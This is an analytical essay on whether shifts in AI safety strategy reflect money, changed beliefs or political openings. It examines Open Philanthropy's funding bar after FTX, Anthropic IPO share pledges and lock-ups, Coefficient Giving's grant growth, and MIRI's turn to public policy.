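Open Philanthropy's assets had been falling with the stock market since the start of 2022. They were down about 40% by July and about half by the end of the year, and in March 2024 they were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

The losses affected global health funding first. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $300 million to the charities that GiveWell recommends, and it tentatively planned to give $500 million in both 2022 and 2023. In July 2022 it cut that year's figure to $350 million (Berger and Favaloro, 2022, *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*). Someone looking only at the grants would have seen a $50 million increase, even though Open Philanthropy had cut its plan by 30%.

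In the same post, Open Philanthropy explained why a higher bar affects some causes more than others. Suppose the first $10 million given to a research group does 2,000 units of good per dollar, and the next $10 million does only 500 because it buys much less research. The group then receives $10 million whether the bar is 600 or 1,900. GiveWell's opportunities decline in value more gradually, so a moderate rise in the bar excludes many of them.

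In 2024, Berger extended this argument to the choice between health and catastrophic risks. The next table shows the argument for an imaginary funder that makes five $20 million grants in each area and then doubles its bar.

| | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each grant per dollar (old bar = 1) | 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 | 1.2, 3, 8, 20, 50 |
| Spending at the old bar | $100 million | $100 million |
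| Spending at the doubled bar | $20 million | $80 million |

Catastrophic risks now receive 80% of the budget instead of 50%, although the funder spends less on them than before and has learned nothing new about them. An observer who sees only their share of the budget could easily mistake the funder's loss of wealth for greater concern about these risks.

This explanation is more credible because its main premise dates from July 2022, four months before FTX failed and ChatGPT came out. Open Philanthropy published the premise to justify a decision about health charities, so it can't have been invented later as an excuse for moving money to AI.

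But Karnofsky's exercise suggests that catastrophic-risk grants were less secure than Berger's description implies. If about 45% of past spending in that area fell below the new bar, much of it must have been fairly close to the old one. Health spending on GiveWell's charities still fell further. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy committed $300 million over three years. That average of $100 million a year was 71% less than in 2022 and 80% less than it had once planned for 2023. GiveWell told its supporters that it would need strong growth in other donations to make up the difference. The two falls aren't strictly comparable, since the bars for health and for catastrophic risks may have risen by different amounts.

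Lost wealth may also not fully explain the GiveWell cut. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives three reasons why the health bar had risen to about 2,100 by 2023: lower assets, better opportunities elsewhere in health, and "shifting allocations in our portfolio". If the third refers to the planned growth in catastrophic-risk work, then the decision to favour that work helped raise the bar, and any belief that contributed to the decision also contributed to the cut.

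The later recovery in assets also counts against a simple wealth explanation. Good Ventures' assets rose by roughly half between the end of 2023 and December 2025, which would put them near or above their 2021 level. Yet Coefficient Giving lowered its bar for health grants only slightly, to about 2,000, and gave GiveWell $175 million for 2026, far below the $500 million a year it had planned when assets were last that high. It explained that it had found better ways to spend money on health, so it no longer had to accept much weaker grants as its wealth grew.

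Seven months later, the organisation halved its health bar to about 1,000, back to its level before the 2023 increase, and raised the GiveWell grant almost sixfold (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, Coefficient Giving, 2026). It did so mainly because it now expected much more future funding from Good Ventures and other donors. Expected funding therefore seems to have mattered more than existing assets, as it had when FTX failed.

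Expecting transformative AI sooner can lead a funder to spend more on health, so high health spending is not reliable evidence that a funder worries little about AI. In its 2026 decision, Coefficient Giving named rapid AI progress as a secondary reason for giving more to health now. If transformative AI arrives soon and goes well, it could make the world so much richer that poor countries need far less aid, and money saved for their health programmes would then have little use.

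### The sale of Wytham Abbey

Open Philanthropy helped buy Wytham Abbey so that people working on catastrophic risks could hold workshops, retreats and conferences there without hiring private venues. It agreed in advance with the owner, Effective Ventures, that it would ask for a sale if the venue was not cost-effective enough. By March 2024 it had asked for one, and Effective Ventures was to spend the proceeds on its running costs and other projects.

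Berger announced the decision in the same article as the plan to double catastrophic-risk spending. He wrote that people had made meaningful use of the venue, but that the grant fell below the new bar. Without that context, an outsider might have taken the decision as a sign that the funder had lost interest in the people who used the building.

Berger did not think this alone made the grant a mistake, because a funder that expects plentiful money should make some grants that would look poor if half the money vanished. Otherwise it is spending too cautiously. He did regret failing to foresee the damage to reputations. As co-chief executive at the time, he hadn't objected because he saw no major risk to Open Philanthropy itself. But critics could mock the building as an "effective altruist castle", and the ridicule also hurt people who had nothing to do with the purchase. He concluded that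 Open Philanthropy should set a higher bar for anything that might look extravagant.

Money and reputation are enough to explain this reversal. Berger's reasons for the original grant and for the sale did not include a change in the probability of catastrophe.

### How clean a test is FTX?

Bankman-Fried's fraud contained no information about how quickly AI was improving or how dangerous it might become. This makes the FTX collapse much more useful for isolating the effect of money than the release of ChatGPT, which affected beliefs and political opportunities at the same time. If every AI safety organisation had settled on a new strategy in the two weeks after FTX failed, before ChatGPT was released, it would be hard to attribute the changes to anything but money.

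ChatGPT came out 20 days after the Future Fund's team resigned, and most strategy changes take months, so we can't tell from dates alone which event caused an organisation to adopt a new strategy in mid-2023. Open Philanthropy's pause is the clearest major decision made between the two events.

The FTX collapse damaged reputations as well as budgets. Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some earlier spending, which gave Open Philanthropy a reason to keep its funding bar high even if the money had come back. He also planned to consider how Open Philanthropy could gain some independence from the effective altruism brand, and other organisations might have moved towards mainstream policy work to escape an embarrassing association. The collapse may also have changed some people's beliefs about AI. Learning that prominent effective altruists had badly misjudged Bankman-Fried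 gave people some reason to trust their judgement about AI less. That would tend to lower risk estimates, so it cannot explain a turn towards AI.

The fall in Meta's shares during the first half of 2022 is a cleaner test of the effect of lost wealth, because it came before both FTX's failure and ChatGPT. Over those months Open Philanthropy lost about 40% of its assets and cut its planned GiveWell grant by 30%. It announced its general pause on catastrophic-risk commitments only in November, after FTX failed. This roughly fits the unequal effect expected from a higher funding bar, though it is only one funder in one year. The later rise in Meta's shares is a less useful test because Meta is a large AI developer, so investors' hopes for AI affect its share price.

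### Organisations with and without FTX money

The best way to separate FTX from ChatGPT would be to compare organisations that depended on FTX with similar ones that did not. ChatGPT reached both groups, but only one lost its funder. Let *D* be the average share of their work that the dependent organisations devote to, say, public campaigning, and *N* the same share for the others. Then

$$\text{effect of losing FTX}=(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})-(N_{\text{after}}-N_{\text{before}})$$

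Suppose the dependent organisations go from 10% to 30% and the others from 10% to 25%. The loss of FTX then explains 5 percentage points of the dependent organisations' increase, and causes common to both groups explain the other 15. The comparison couldn't show how much of those 15 points came from new beliefs and how much from new political opportunities, because ChatGPT brought both.

To carry this out, a researcher would need to know what share of its 2023 budget each organisation was expecting, at the start of November 2022, to receive from FTX. A list of past grants is a poor substitute because it omits grants promised but not yet paid and the risk of having to return money.

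The two groups would also differ in ways unrelated to the collapse. The Future Fund let more than a hundred people recommend grants from their own budgets, and 110 of the 168 grants and investments they had made by June 2022 were for less than $50,000. Many recipients must have been small projects that could change direction more easily than an established institute. Some organisations also chose FTX deliberately. The head of Lightcone, another recipient of Future Fund money, wrote in the comments on Beckstead and colleagues' letter that he had preferred FTX's money to Open Philanthropy's, partly because taking it would leave other funders with more to spend on better uses. He also expected it to come with more freedom. Organisations that value independence this much may be quicker to change strategy whoever funds them.

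FTX's failure also affected organisations that had never taken its money, because they now had to meet Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants. Meanwhile, some former FTX grantees received replacement funding. Both effects make the two groups more alike, so comparing them would probably understate how much the loss of money mattered.

Open Philanthropy's ranked list could provide a better comparison. It included some grants by FTX-linked funders, so a researcher could compare organisations just above the new bar with those just below it. Grantmakers would have judged the two groups similar in quality, but those above the bar would have had a much better chance of replacing their lost funding. However, Karnofsky published little about where particular grants ranked. In the comments on his post, people from Rethink Priorities and Lightcone offered to let him publish their tiers, while others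 feared that readers would treat a judgement about one grant as a verdict on a whole organisation.

Comparing Open Philanthropy's AI grants with its biosecurity grants would also help. The Future Fund had given more to biological risks than to AI by June 2022, and ChatGPT had much less bearing on pandemics. If Open Philanthropy expanded mainly to replace FTX's money, its biosecurity grants should have grown about as fast as its AI grants. If its AI grants grew much faster, the cause was probably specific to AI, though it could as easily have been politics or better research opportunities as alarm about the risk.

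There is little evidence from the organisations themselves. The Center for AI Safety had taken millions from FTX, and in 2023 it published a widely reported statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI, whose largest funder over its history was Open Philanthropy, also turned to public communication that year. The main funding at risk was different for each organisation, but both moved in the same direction, which suggests a shared cause, such as the public's new interest in AI. However, these are only two cases, and the Center for AI Safety was too new to have had a settled strategy to abandon.

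80,000 Hours shows that a financial shock can take years to have its full effect. When Effective Ventures settled with the FTX estate, it announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations, because the crisis had made the drawbacks of keeping them together more obvious. 80,000 Hours completed its separation in April 2025, within weeks of announcing its new focus on AGI. If the coming separation affected the timing of that change in focus, then FTX's collapse indirectly affected it too, and a comparison that stopped at the end of 2023 would miss this effect.

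## New wealth from shares in AI companies

The fortunes that donors gained in 2026 came from AI's commercial success, whereas FTX failed for reasons unrelated to AI. These fortunes are largely lab equity, meaning shares in companies that develop advanced AI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which put the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Its founders and about half its staff had already promised part of their holdings to charity.

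### The sums and the dates

Anthropic has also promised shares of its own. In October 2026, its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares, and the board may add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Anthropic also matches the shares that staff pledge. Longer-serving staff get three matching shares for each one they pledge and newer staff get one, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their own shares.

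| Commitment | Value at $83 a share | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | After a lock-up of up to 180 days |
| Company match on staff pledges | $46 billion | No earlier than the pledges |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | After a lock-up of up to 365 days, partly sooner |

The staff figures are TechCrunch estimates made at about $95 a share, restated here at the listing price. They imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock must be matched at the higher rate. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the holdings of about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, which means staff have pledged only around a tenth of what they own. Anthropic expects roughly 20% of its shares to go to the public good in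 total, according to a passage reproduced in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The estimates in the table add up to somewhat less.

The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain item. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes them as voluntary and revocable. Sataua (2026) calculated in October, in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, that they were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price. They were worth $112 billion at the listing price, although no founder had pledged more.

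No one knows how much of this wealth will reach AI safety. The founders have not settled on recipients, and Anthropic names helping workers displaced by AI as one possible use of its fund. Global health and animal charities also hope for a share.

A lock-up bars insiders from selling their shares for a period after a stock market listing. For most Anthropic holders it lasts up to 180 days from the prospectus of 18 November 2026, until 17 May 2027, and for the founders it lasts until 18 November 2027. The lock-up for most holders can end early after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027, and the founders' can end early after the third-quarter results. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees also cannot give away most of their shares before the spring, so they can't avoid the wait by donating stock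 directly.

Some cash was available sooner. In late February 2026 Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, for the first time, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. At the time, investors valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also provided for some existing shareholders to sell in the November offering.

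Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, invested early in Anthropic and hold, or held, a stake worth billions of dollars. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the couple moved the stake into a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders can't tell when it sells shares or whom it funds.

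The other is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. His current stake in the company is unclear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he finances, gave about $35 million in 2025 and planned to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. If Tallinn kept most of his stake, his paper wealth grew greatly while the fund's giving stayed about level.

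### Why a rising share price is ambiguous

An AI developer's share price reflects the profits investors expect, which depend on how capable its models will become and how soon. A single advance can therefore both enrich a donor who owns shares in the company and give everyone a reason to expect advanced AI sooner.

In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from about September 2026, Coefficient Giving's head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gives several reasons for having shortened their timelines. One is "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies", which is also a large part of why those companies' shares are worth so much.

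In the budget model, a boom in AI shares can both raise *V* (the value of AI safety work) and lower the cost-effectiveness bar, and the two changes are hard to tell apart. If the field total doubles, *V* may have risen by 41% while the bar fell by 29%. There was little reason for the FTX collapse to change *V*, so an observer could attribute the response to money. After a boom, as after ChatGPT's release, the observer should think belief revision more likely from the start, and will then learn little more from what any one donor does.

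If AI progress stalled and Anthropic's shares collapsed, donors would have less to give and also a reason to lengthen their timelines, so it would again be hard to tell whether money or beliefs had changed an organisation's strategy.

But share prices also move for reasons other than AI progress, such as interest rates, the fortunes of rival companies and the general mood of the market. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $87.64 two sessions later. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the staff pledges and the matches were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at the lower close. AGI is unlikely to have become noticeably more distant over that weekend. If donors' plans also followed price movements unrelated to AI progress, money would be the more likely cause.

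Expecting AGI sooner can even lead an employee to delay a gift. Many Anthropic employees seem to believe that investors undervalue the company, and Transformer reports that would-be buyers struggled to find employees willing to sell. An employee who expects AGI soon has a reason to sell now, because safety work needs money more urgently, but also a reason to wait, because the shares should rise further. Low giving before AGI arrives would therefore be weak evidence that staff think AGI is far off.

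New wealth can also change donors' average risk estimate, weighted by money, without changing anyone's mind. For example, one donor might have $90 million and put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%, while another has $10 million, mostly in AI company shares, and puts it at 20%. Their weighted average is 6.5%. If the second donor's fortune grows tenfold, the average rises to about 13%. This kind of shift is probably happening in AI safety, because people who expected powerful AI early were more likely to join an AI company or invest in one. Grants across the field could then shift towards the priorities of people with short timelines, even if nobody's timeline changed.

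### Giving before the money arrives

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project to detect new pathogens at the non-profit SecureBio, argued that the prospect of Anthropic money was a reason to give sooner, because a small donor's dollar does more good this year if much more money will reach the same charities next year. Transformer reports that Kaufman expected to give sooner himself and that other members of the Effective Altruism Forum soon joined the discussion. In February Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, urged organisations to prepare for the media attention the money would bring.

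The effect can be large. Suppose a funder has $400 million to spend over two years, and other donors will give $200 million in the first year and $1 billion in the second. If the funder splits its money evenly, the field receives $400 million and then $1.2 billion. On the logarithmic curve, the next dollar then does three times as much good in the first year as in the second. On the flatter curve that Open Philanthropy once used for GiveWell, it does 51% more good. On both curves, the funder should spend all $400 million in the first year. That is twice what it would give that year under an even split, though no new money has arrived and its view of AI has not changed.

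Expected money can also have the opposite effect, as when a funder with a fixed bar holds back to leave room for others. Here, giving early has an advantage because charities can't absorb a large, sudden increase in funding. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. A group with 50 staff by 2027 could make much better use of a large gift than a group with five.

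A funder's later spending could distinguish this explanation from a change of belief. A funder that has only brought its spending forward should spend less once the new donors arrive. One that has become more alarmed should keep spending heavily, unless the new money has made further grants much less valuable. Testing this requires separate figures for each donor's money, because an adviser such as Coefficient Giving may direct growing sums even if its original donors cut back.

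Charities with no connection to AI risk have also been preparing for this money. Pollard describes how GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, secured investment in 2026 to build a supply chain for the mobile phones its recipients need. A new view of AI's dangers would not explain that decision. It shows that the prospect of money from AI company shares can change an organisation's plans well before the lock-ups end, and AI safety groups had at least as much reason to expect some of that money.

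### Coefficient Giving's growth since 2024

The biggest expansion in AI safety funding came before most of the new shareholders could sell anything. Coefficient Giving published these figures for what it had committed:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by about September |

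It committed $352 million to the AI work in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in the whole of 2025.

Cash from Anthropic's staff can't explain the doubling in 2025, because the first employee share sale was in February 2026. It could have contributed to the growth in 2026, but only through that sale, because in August the listing was still three months away and the main lock-up wasn't due to end for another nine months.

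Most of the money in 2025 came from Good Ventures. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving reported that it had directed over $1 billion across all causes that year, including over $200 million from other donors. If those donors gave, say, $220 million and all of it went to the AI work, Good Ventures would still have supplied $131 million of the $351 million. The true figure is probably much higher, because other donors have given heavily to global health. Coefficient Giving told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from them for global health and wellbeing over the last few years.

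The division is less clear for 2026. In March, Coefficient Giving said that Good Ventures was still its largest funding partner and was "eager to accelerate" its giving, but it has not published how much of the $1 billion for AI comes from Good Ventures. The non-profit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake could be funding some of the same work, so an early investor's Anthropic shares might already have contributed, even though employees' shares mostly had not.

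In a post about its AI work, Coefficient Giving gives two reasons for urgency. Many experts, and the head of the programme, now expect transformative AI sooner, potentially within a few years. The organisation is also preparing for a possible wave of new donations. Only the first reason is a revised belief about AI, and the organisation does not say in the post how much each contributed. It adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off.

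Biosecurity grants offer a rough check on whether the funder had become more worried about AI alone, since it should then have moved its portfolio towards AI. The AI work received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. If biosecurity grants continued at the pace of the first eight months of 2026, the ratio for that year would be between four and five. The lack of a rise in this ratio and the organisation's growing spending on global health and farm animals suggest that the funder is richer, or expects to be, more than that it has changed its view of a single risk.

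The check has limits. The same manager oversees AI safety and biosecurity and sped up both. Concern about AI might also raise both budgets, because AI that helps people design pathogens is a reason to spend more on biosecurity. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years may also want to spend faster on everything.

Coefficient Giving halved its health bar in July 2026, which gives another way to estimate how much of the growth money could explain. In the earlier example, a funder provides $200 million of a field's $400 million. If its bar for AI grants also halved, the logarithmic curve implies that the field total would double to $800 million and the funder's contribution would triple to $600 million. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are growing about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, which in the example means $1.2 billion from the funder and a total of $1.4 billion. *V*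 would have to rise by 75% to explain the rest of the growth.

That 75% could reflect a higher risk estimate or better research opportunities. On the flatter curve, halving the bar would raise the field total more than sixfold, enough to account for the whole increase. The estimate also assumes that the bars for health and AI moved together, but Coefficient Giving only sometimes compares returns across causes.

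Growth in commitments also overstates growth in yearly spending, because a multi-year grant counts in full when the funder makes it. Coefficient Giving recently granted $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is nearly half as large as the August total, so a few decisions can change the annual figure substantially.

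Part of the jump in 2026 came from faster grantmaking. Coefficient Giving warned in March that a shortage of staff time might limit its AI giving that year. It then shortened its investigations and required fewer approvals, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its investigator. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Berger had already changed his view of AI progress when he gave the March warning. The most visible changes after that were in how fast the organisation could make grants and how much money it expected.

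### What the lock-up dates could show

The lock-ups provide a better test for 2027. Anthropic and its bankers set the terms in November 2026, before anyone could know what AI models would do the following spring. If gifts from Anthropic staff rise sharply when their lock-up ends, the most likely cause is that they can finally sell their shares. Their beliefs about AI might also change that week, but there is no reason to expect that more than in any other week.

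A comparison group would make the test stronger. Suppose Anthropic staff give $100 million to AI safety in the quarter before the lock-up ends and $500 million in the quarter after it. Donors without lab equity, who have seen the same AI news, increase their giving by 25% over the same period, from $200 million to $250 million. If staff respond to news in the same way, news alone would have raised their giving to $125 million, and access to cash would account for the other $375 million.

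Founders must wait longer than staff to sell their shares, which allows a second test. If staff gifts jump in May and founders' gifts jump in November, changed beliefs would explain this only if the two groups became alarmed six months apart, each just as its shares became saleable. Similarly, a research institute that adopts a new agenda within weeks of the lock-up's end, with funding from current or former Anthropic staff, has probably responded to money or to the donors' interests.

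However, the early-release terms weaken the test because they allow the lock-ups to end soon after Anthropic reports quarterly results, which are also news about AI. If revenue has risen sharply, shareholders may become able to sell in the same week that they gain a reason to shorten their timelines. Researchers could compare the response with the response to other strong results that don't trigger a release of shares.

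Another problem is that organisations can change strategy before the money they expect arrives. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving was already preparing for larger growth in 2027 and 2028, and during 2025 it had expanded the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten. An organisation that hires in 2026 for money it expects in 2027 changes strategy long before the lock-up ends. Payments would then jump on schedule but fund work already under way, so an observer who looked for a change of agenda in May 2027 would wrongly conclude that money had made no difference.

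Many gifts will also pass through donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor give shares to a sponsoring charity now and recommend grants later. US law does not require these funds to pay out a minimum each year, so shares could enter them in May 2027 and reach working charities years later. A researcher would need to date both the transfer into the fund and the grant out of it, because only the transfer is closely linked to the lock-up.

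Even quick donors need someone to find good projects. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches funders with scientific work, told Pollard that turning wealth into grants is "not an automatic step". A jump at the lock-up date would therefore be good evidence that cash mattered, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

### Work that suits shareholders

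Wealth from AI company shares could also affect which kinds of safety work grow. A donor whose fortune depends on an AI company may be more willing to fund research that makes its products safer than a campaign to halt its business. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes a forum user who predicted that donors from the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also says that groups such as PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests.

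The worry is greatest for organisations that check the companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI developers commission outside reviews, and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has noted that the company's employees could become major donors to potential reviewers. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares might still depend on donations from people who do.

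This new wealth can change the field without any donor applying pressure. If shareholders give to the research they already like, the groups doing it will grow and others will not, even if every group keeps its agenda. Someone looking at the whole field might then think that experts had come to favour technical research over campaigning. The effect would be especially easy to confuse with that of the improved research prospects Coefficient Giving cites to explain the growth in its technical grants, since both favour the same work.

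Not everyone with lab equity opposes restrictions on AI. Moskovitz said at the time of the listing that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down, according to the report that Matrice Jacobine reproduces. By March 2026 Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to four candidates whom Transformer tracked, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who both favour AI safety regulation. These examples count against the idea that shareholders want no rules at all, but much less against the narrower worry about groups that want to stop frontier development altogether.

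Some recipients limit whose donations they accept. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. It said it usually applies tighter limits in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, has a stricter written policy and currently refuses personal donations from any employee of a frontier AI company. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer looked in March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of those companies.

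METR's stated rule would still allow a gift from an Anthropic engineer METR had never worked with, although its stricter practice might not. A rule about direct donations also doesn't settle how to treat money that arrives through a donor-advised fund or a grantmaker that pools many people's gifts. Transformer notes that many of the people who monitor Anthropic already share its employees' outlook, a problem no donation policy can remove.

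After the lock-ups end, a researcher could use the differences between these policies to test whether shareholders' money changes what groups work on. If groups that accept the money move towards work that AI companies find useful, and similar groups that refuse it do not, the money is a likely cause. If both kinds of group move, better research opportunities or a shared change of view would be more plausible explanations. The researcher would have to record each group's policy and agenda before May 2027, because a group might loosen its rules once it is offered money.

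## Political openings after ChatGPT

A political opening can change an organisation's strategy even if its leaders receive no new money and learn nothing new about AI. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of such openings in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on nearly 250 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington.

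Kingdon described three processes that run largely separately. Officials come to see certain conditions as problems, often after a crisis or other striking event. Specialists develop proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. Politics changes with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a willing government exist at the same time. It closes when officials think they have dealt with the problem, when they try to act and fail, when public attention moves on, or when new people take office.

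Some advocates wait years for a chance to promote a proposal. When the chance comes, they have to act at once because it may not last. We should therefore expect a burst of advocacy from people whose beliefs haven't changed. Some new converts may join them, but the burst doesn't show that there are any.

ChatGPT made AI look like a problem to many people who had never thought about it. The main signs of an opening came over the following year:

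- On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, publishes an open letter asking AI developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.
- On 29 March, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky calls in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to Stewart, the article is the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and leads to questions at a White House press briefing.
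- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction risk. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign it.
- On 30 October, President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.
- On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosts the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States announce the first government AI safety institutes around the same time.
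- On 6 December, the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opens a forum on "doomsday scenarios" by asking those present how likely they think one is.

MIRI only partly fits Kingdon's picture of the patient advocate. It had worked on the dangers of AI since about 2003, but it had no long-standing plan for governments to adopt. Until shortly before 2023, it thought technical research was the better hope because an international halt would be so hard to achieve. Its governance team did not publish a draft treaty until 2025.

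### MIRI's statements before and after ChatGPT

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares explained why he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in their 2017 research push. One reason was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. MIRI listed three options: broaden its range of research approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or carry its existing theories forward in another form. All three were technical research, although MIRI's leaders were also pessimistic about most of the research others were proposing.

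On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity achieve "death with dignity". The strategy announcement was an April Fool's joke, but he did think humanity would almost certainly fail to survive advanced AI. He advised people to work for small improvements in the odds without pretending that the odds were good, and to talk plainly about how bad things looked. The plain talk in MIRI's later communications work therefore predates ChatGPT, although at the time MIRI aimed its outreach mostly at technical readers.

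Yudkowsky did not speak for everyone at MIRI, but his colleagues were also pessimistic. About a year earlier, five MIRI researchers had answered a survey on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not do what its operators intend. Their estimates ranged from 66% to 98%.

The turn to a wider public began in February 2023, when Yudkowsky appeared on the podcast Bankless, and continued with the TIME article. The reception surprised MIRI. The campaign was already seven months old when MIRI appointed Malo Bourgon as chief executive that October, so the change of leadership can't have started it. In January 2024 Bourgon published the explanation, in which he cited less hope for technical solutions and more hope for government action.

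The dates fit the second reason better, because MIRI lost most of its hope in its own research two years before ChatGPT's release but turned to governments only after it.

But the earlier pessimism about technical research may still have been necessary. Suppose MIRI's leaders once gave research a 5% chance of averting catastrophe and policy 0.5%. If their estimate for research fell to 2%, research would still be the better option, which roughly matches MIRI's behaviour from 2020 to 2022. If their estimate for policy then rose to 3%, policy would become the better option. Had the estimate for research stayed at 5%, the same political opening would not have made policy the better option. On these invented but plausible numbers, MIRI needed both the pessimism and the opening to change strategy, and the opening determined when it did.

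Someone could share MIRI's view of the danger and still doubt its new strategy. In a dissenting note to the January 2024 update, one colleague argued that research remained MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term. The colleague also expected more from influencing AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years. The disagreement was mostly about how much governments would do.

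Political hopes had affected risk estimates at MIRI before. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave humanity about a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He raised this to double digits after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him. He later lowered it again, partly because the political situation had got worse. Someone who reasons this way would treat a policy window as evidence that the risk is lower.

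### Could money explain MIRI's turn?

MIRI did not need new donors in 2023. In May 2021 it had announced two very large gifts in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave $15.6 million and became MIRI's largest supporter ever, ahead of Open Philanthropy. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4.4 million. Open Philanthropy had granted MIRI about $7.7 million in 2020.

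According to ProPublica's collection of tax data, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI had net assets of $29.6 million at the end of 2021. The later figures below come from MIRI's *Independent Auditor's Report for 2023* (2024), *Independent Auditors' Report for 2024* (2025) and *Independent Auditors' Report for 2025*.

| Millions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
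| Gifts and grants received | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Net assets at end of year | 23.8 | 19.7 | 15.2 | 12.4 |
| Spending on research | 3.6 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Spending on outreach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Total spending | 5.4 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.7 |

At the end of 2022, just before it changed strategy, MIRI had enough money to cover more than four years of spending at that year's rate. Donors had restricted the use of about half of it, but the rest would still have lasted more than two years. FTX's failure did not directly threaten MIRI either, since neither FTX nor its founder is among the donors of $500,000 or more listed in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials*.

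Gifts to MIRI fell in both 2023 and 2024, the first two years of its new strategy, so there is no sign that donors rewarded the change. In December 2024 MIRI wrote that it didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would also support communications and policy. An organisation mainly trying to please donors would probably have found this out before changing its strategy.

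The anonymous donor's spending cap was not holding MIRI back. MIRI could spend no more than $2.5 million of the gift in each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million became available in 2025, when its outreach spending more than doubled. But MIRI already had $9 million of unrestricted money at the end of 2024, more than it spent in all of 2025. It also paid for much of the new outreach by cutting research.

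So a shortage of money didn't cause the turn, and a new donor's wishes very probably didn't either. But the 2021 gifts may have made it possible. MIRI could spend two years looking for a plan, and then adopt one its old supporters might dislike, because it didn't need to raise money in the meantime. A poorer institute with the same beliefs might have had to keep doing whatever its funders would pay for.

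### The traces of an opening

If an organisation changes its strategy because of a political opening, its policy and communications work should grow relative to its technical research, because the opening makes only policy and communications more likely to succeed. At MIRI, outreach's share of combined spending on research and outreach rose from 5% in 2022 to 16% in 2023, 35% in 2024 and 68% in 2025.

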